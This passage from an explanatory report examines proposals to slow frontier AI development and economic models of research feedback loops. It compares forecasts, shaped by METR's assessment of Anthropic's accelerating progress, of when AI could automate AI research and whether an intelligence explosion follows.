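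OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. They want a limit on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise once they had proved their safeguards were adequate. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to gauge intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons between them difficult. The proposal also doesn't specify what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

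### Objections to slowing down, and to slowing down too little

Some people see no need to slow AI development. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the idea, and his company would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models. President Trump has also been sceptical. In 2025 his former AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this is unlikely, because companies usually gain influence over regulation slowly and out of public view, while the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

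Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that a slower pace could also benefit the leading developers financially, because each stronger model costs more to build. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

The main reason a company might not slow down alone is that it could fall behind its competitors. OpenAI said its September pause did hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai. But competitors that agree among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that applied to every US developer would solve that problem, though it would not bind developers in China.

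Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the proposals are far too weak for this reason. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a slowdown lasting many years would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that they are serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

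## What models of the whole cycle predict

What a slowdown would prevent depends on how AI would progress without one. The research loop alone seems to have a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, but better models also bring in revenue, which companies spend on chips for the next models. Several economists have modelled these loops together, and forecasters have tried to predict when the resulting progress would happen.

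### Adding money to the condition

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to three loops, whose strengths add up:

research loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1

The research loop works as before. In the training loop, more capable models bring in money, which buys training compute and data for the next ones. Its strength is

(response of money to capability) × (response of capability to training compute + response of capability to data)

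If the training loop were strong enough, progress could speed up without better algorithms, just because developers kept buying more chips and data.

In the experiment loop, the money buys compute for research, which speeds up the discovery of algorithms. Its strength is

(response of money to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) × (response of discovery to research compute) ÷ β

Research compute here means both experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Dividing by β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. "Money" can mean one company's revenue or the output of a whole economy. If better AI brought in no extra money, the training and experiment loops would have zero strength, and only the condition for the research loop would remain.

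Cunningham and colleagues have not calculated this longer condition, which needs five more elasticities. The following calculation is a rough illustration, not their estimate. Suppose a developer's revenue triples every year, about the rate they cite for AI companies, while the ECI rises by 15 points a year. Each point then brings in about 7% more revenue (ln 3 ÷ 15 = 0.073). Capability responds to training compute with an elasticity of about 6.5, so the training loop has a strength of 0.073 × 6.5, or 0.48. Adding the research loop's strength of 0.56 gives 1.04, which exceeds 1 although neither loop does alone.

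That sum leaves out data and the experiment loop, and including them would raise it. But it also treats a fourfold uplift for staff as a fourfold rise in all research effort. If labour makes up only a third of research effort and compute the rest, the research loop is much weaker, and the experiment loop adds two thirds of 0.48, or 0.32.

| Loop | Staff uplift applies to all research effort | Labour is a third of research effort |
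|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Training, without data | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Experiment | Left out | 0.32 |
| Sum | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |

Both versions give a result so close to 1 that a small change in any input would reverse the answer. For example, revenue also grows because companies hire sales staff and customers get used to a product. If better models caused only half of the growth, the training loop would have a strength of 0.24 and the sum in the first version would be 0.80. With Anthropic's recent 14-fold growth in a year, however, the training loop alone would reach 1.14. But some of Anthropic's new revenue probably came from its competitors' customers, so this figure can't hold for the whole industry.

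The condition also assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% larger purchases of chips and data. One company can increase its purchases this much if its orders barely affect the price of chips, but the whole industry can't when chips are scarce. For an entire economy, the loop is currently very weak. US output grows by roughly 2.5% a year, and even if AI caused all of that growth, the training loop would have a strength of only about 0.01. Investors pay for much of the computing, and their expectations may respond to a new model much more strongly than revenue does, but can also fall much faster.

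The sum also doesn't show how soon progress would speed up. If it exceeds 1 only because of the training and experiment loops, acceleration could take years to become visible, since new chips arrive slowly.

### Research sectors that speed each other up

Cunningham and colleagues took the mathematics for this condition from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, in which Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

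A made-up example with two sectors shows why this matters. The table gives the change in the speed of progress after a 1% improvement in software, hardware or both.

| Speed of progress in | Software 1% better | Hardware 1% better | Both 1% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.8% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| Hardware | +0.4% | +0.7% | +1.1% |

If only software improves, a 1% gain speeds up software progress by 0.8%, which is less than 1%, so its growth rate falls. Hardware's growth rate also falls if only hardware improves. But when both improve by 1%, both speed up by 1.1%, and their growth rates rise. Economists call the 1.1 the dominant eigenvalue of the table, and growth becomes explosive if it exceeds 1. If the links between the two sectors were half as strong, the figures in the last column would be 0.95% and 0.9%, and progress in both would slow. A study of software alone could therefore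 correctly find that software can't sustain acceleration by itself and still be wrong about AI progress as a whole.

Davidson and colleagues find that automating research strengthens both this feedback between sectors and the economic loop. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

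The simulation assumes that AI has already automated software research, so it doesn't imply a singularity by 2032. It is more useful for showing that a little automation outside software has a large effect once AI does all the software research. The very fast growth it predicts in the years before the infinite end point is the part to take seriously.

Even that growth would require hardware to respond unusually quickly. Building two chip factories in a row would take more than six years at the speed of TSMC's first one in Arizona, so most of the early hardware gains would have to come from better chip designs, more output from existing factories, or much faster construction.

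### More tasks, and less compute for each

Tadepalli expects an intelligence explosion, if one happened, to be too fast for chip supply to play much part, so he keeps both chips and human researchers fixed and asks whether software progress could still accelerate. He therefore differs from Davidson and colleagues mainly on whether hardware would respond in time.

In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that complement each other. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work AI gets done on those tasks with one unit of inference compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both of these to be greater than 1:

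efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here, a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort, β for ideas getting harder to find, and σ for how easily one task can substitute for another.

Each return is the number of times a quantity doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The efficiency return is above 1 if AI efficiency more than doubles as a result, and that gain is more than enough to support the next doubling of research. The capability return is the same measure for the maximum research a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour, which depends on how many tasks still need people.

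Neither capability nor efficiency can make up for a lack of the other. The tasks that still need people limit research, however little compute the agents use. If new models could do more tasks but needed as much compute for each, a laboratory would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

Tadepalli estimates both returns by comparing growth rates. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, and his combined estimate of efficiency progress is about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

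Capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He uses the human completion times of 96 METR tasks to estimate how work is distributed between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and another to 8%.

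Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute. He counts only the software share because his scenario has no new chips, and this gives a capability return of 3.45. At that return, doubling the total research done so far would raise the ceiling set by human tasks 11-fold. He estimates that it would also make AI 2.1 times as efficient.

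The efficiency estimate is therefore closer to the threshold. The capability estimate relies on stronger assumptions, particularly that METR's tasks resemble real AI research, but it has more room for error. Even if the time horizon on real research grew only half as fast as on METR's tasks, the capability return would be about 1.7.

### Why the 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli tested how much these results depend on uncertain data by running the calculation 200,000 times, each time drawing the six inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates.

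| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% in the first row is the share of draws that produce an intelligence explosion, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of one. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is. The result depends heavily on those ranges. An explosion occurs in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of that progress differ so widely that a researcher who trusted one more than another could defend a much higher or lower figure.

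The definition of research effort matters as much. Tadepalli counts only staff, while Cunningham and colleagues also include compute and assume that research effort triples every year. Using their growth rate would lower his efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.84, and his baseline would no longer produce an explosion.

The model also leaves out factors that could change the result in either direction. It doesn't include experimental compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't slow research, although Whitfill and Wu's data suggest it might. But AI never takes over all research tasks in the model, and better-than-human judgement about what to research counts only as a gain in efficiency.

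Tadepalli's result, which sounds more favourable to an explosion, applies to a later stage than Cunningham and colleagues' finding that feedback isn't yet strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether one more ECI point speeds up research enough now, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating in the long run, after AI had taken over most tasks. Feedback in the research loop could therefore be too weak in 2026 but strong enough later to keep progress accelerating.

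His model implies that regulators could prevent an explosion by holding back efficiency alone, because an explosion needs both returns to exceed 1. The efficiency return would have to fall by only about 6% at his baseline, but by 60% at the top of his 95% range, where it is 2.52. Regulators would need better measurements to know which case applied, and limiting efficiency would also keep AI more expensive for customers.

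### Software first or deployment first

The best-known case for software coming first is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 analysis for Forethought. They assume AI can do all AI research and ask whether algorithmic progress could then keep accelerating on the same chips. They estimate that each doubling of research effort brings between one and four doublings of software efficiency, so progress would probably accelerate. They think the need to retrain models and run large experiments would slow this down, but that laboratories could find ways around both.

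"Software first" is a claim about speed, and hardware feedback could still be stronger. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each kind of feedback could sustain acceleration by itself:

| Feedback through | Chance that it suffices alone |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 50% |
| Better chip technology | About 65% |
| Production of more chips | About 80% |

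If these judgements are right, the chance that at least one loop is enough must be at least 80%. The loops most likely to be enough are also the slowest to take effect, so software could still come first.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who founded the start-up Mechanize, expect broad deployment to lead instead. They think AI will transform the economy mainly by doing many kinds of ordinary work, of which research is only one. An AI that could replace an AI researcher would have to plan long projects, work with other people, and notice when something had gone wrong. Those skills would also let it do many other jobs, so companies should already be using it widely by the time it can run a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the three as saying that data could be a bottleneck, which would give developers another reason to depend on deployment.

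Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI built this kind of feedback into GATE, a model of AI and the whole economy. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks. This raises output, and the economy invests part of the gain in more chips and better algorithms, although expanding very quickly costs extra. GATE's standard value for how easily one task can make up for another is 0.61. Tadepalli uses the same number for AI research, so the two models treat bottlenecks alike. But AI progress in GATE depends on the growth of the whole economy, while a laboratory in Tadepalli's model can accelerate even if the economy around it hardly changes.

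The two camps disagree most about whether AI research is a narrow skill that AI can master well before most other work, and also about how much progress better algorithms can bring without more chips. So far, the order of events fits the software-first view better. Research at Anthropic sped up while nine in ten executives still saw no effect of AI on their firms' productivity. But Anthropic's spending on compute for research and internal use also grew about fivefold in a year, partly funded by rising sales, so it's unclear from its record what would have happened with a fixed stock of chips.

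A company's priorities could also decide which loop comes first. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra worries that developers will aim their models mainly at AI and hardware research and earn just enough money to keep going. For example, they might not build a good personal assistant if they expected it to be much easier once research had accelerated. Deployment would then lag because developers chose to wait, and outsiders would get less warning from the products they could see.

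Cotra asked Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects slower change, what would change his mind. He agreed that it would be very strong evidence if companies started letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development is only a step in that direction, because people still supervise the work.

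### Forecasts that moved by three years

The AI Futures Project makes dated forecasts based on the software-first view. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI rapidly taking over AI research. Its forecasters now use two milestones, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that can take over AI research and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" that can do all white-collar work.

Mowshowitz quotes the project's November 2026 update in his post *Quickly, There's No Time*. Eli Lifland moved his median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. All the project's forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

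METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before influenced the AI Futures Project most. The project calculates that if METR is right about how much of this speedup comes from AI, the acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had put the chance of such a speedup in benchmark trends at only about 4%.

Other forecasters had also thought a large acceleration unlikely. In August 2025, METR published a survey on whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave it 8%. METR's doubling at one company doesn't settle that question, but anyone who gave those estimates should probably raise them.

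A three-year change is still a lot to base largely on one report, when METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He argues that anyone who took the developers' earlier statements seriously should have changed their forecast months before. He also questions whether forecasts should depend so much on a few points on a graph.

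Naam disputes the trend itself. He and the AI Futures forecasters disagree about whether gains on well-defined tests carry over to messy work. In automated research, this matters most for judgement, or "research taste", which many people in the debate treat as the main thing humans still contribute. If models' taste improves along with their benchmark scores, one more year of fast progress might be enough for laboratories to hand research over to them. If it improves more slowly, laboratories could keep getting better models without reaching that point.

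The AI Futures forecast also differs from Tadepalli's model in how it treats taste. Tadepalli assumes that an AI with better taste than any person does a task more efficiently, and he treats this as equivalent to having more AI labour for it. In the AI Futures forecast, superhuman taste is a major cause of acceleration in its own right. His model could therefore predict no explosion under conditions where the forecast would predict one.

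### From twice the pace to superintelligence within a year

Drawing on METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Cotra estimates how much AI must speed up Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double. Growth in training compute supplies part of that progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more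 and more just to maintain the pace. She concludes that AI must make researchers about ten times as fast. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because both figures are very uncertain. The table repeats the calculation for METR's central estimate and the two values that wouldn't surprise METR. It assumes compute supplied half of the earlier progress and leaves out the extra help needed as ideas run out.

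| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Uplift if labour is half of research effort | Uplift if labour is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 4 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 | 125 |

The required uplift would be smaller if better models also made each experiment more informative, or if something other than AI caused part of the acceleration.

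Getting from a tenfold uplift to superintelligence within a year depends on compounding. Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, which would bring the next models sooner. But uplift can rise quickly without progress accelerating, as her point about easy ideas implies.

Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both used to triple each year, and the return to research is 1. For efficiency to keep growing at twice that rate, or ninefold a year, research effort must also grow ninefold a year. More staff and chips still supply a threefold increase, so AI must supply another threefold increase every year. If labour has a weight of one half in research effort, uplift must rise ninefold each year to supply that increase.

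The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about four in April 2026 to about 12 in October, a rate of ninefold a year. Taken at face value, this would be just enough to keep algorithmic progress at twice its old rate. To keep it at three times the old rate, as the table's middle row requires, uplift would have to rise 81-fold a year. For the acceleration to compound, uplift would have to rise even faster, or the return to research would have to be higher than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

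The historical data don't settle whether progress is compounding. A single steeper line since October 2025 fits the scores of Anthropic's models fairly well, and such a line represents faster progress at a steady rate. The recent rise that METR saw in some growth rates only hints at compounding. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

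Much of the disagreement is about evidence that few people have seen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the public version of METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra herself says the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. The article also notes that most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think they are a few years away.

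Anthropic's next models will test Cotra's extrapolation. At the pace since October 2025, the company's index should rise by about 14 or 15 points every six months. A clearly larger rise would support the extrapolation, while a similar one would mean that the faster pace had held without compounding. A small rise in early 2027 would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the delay to pretraining or from weak feedback.
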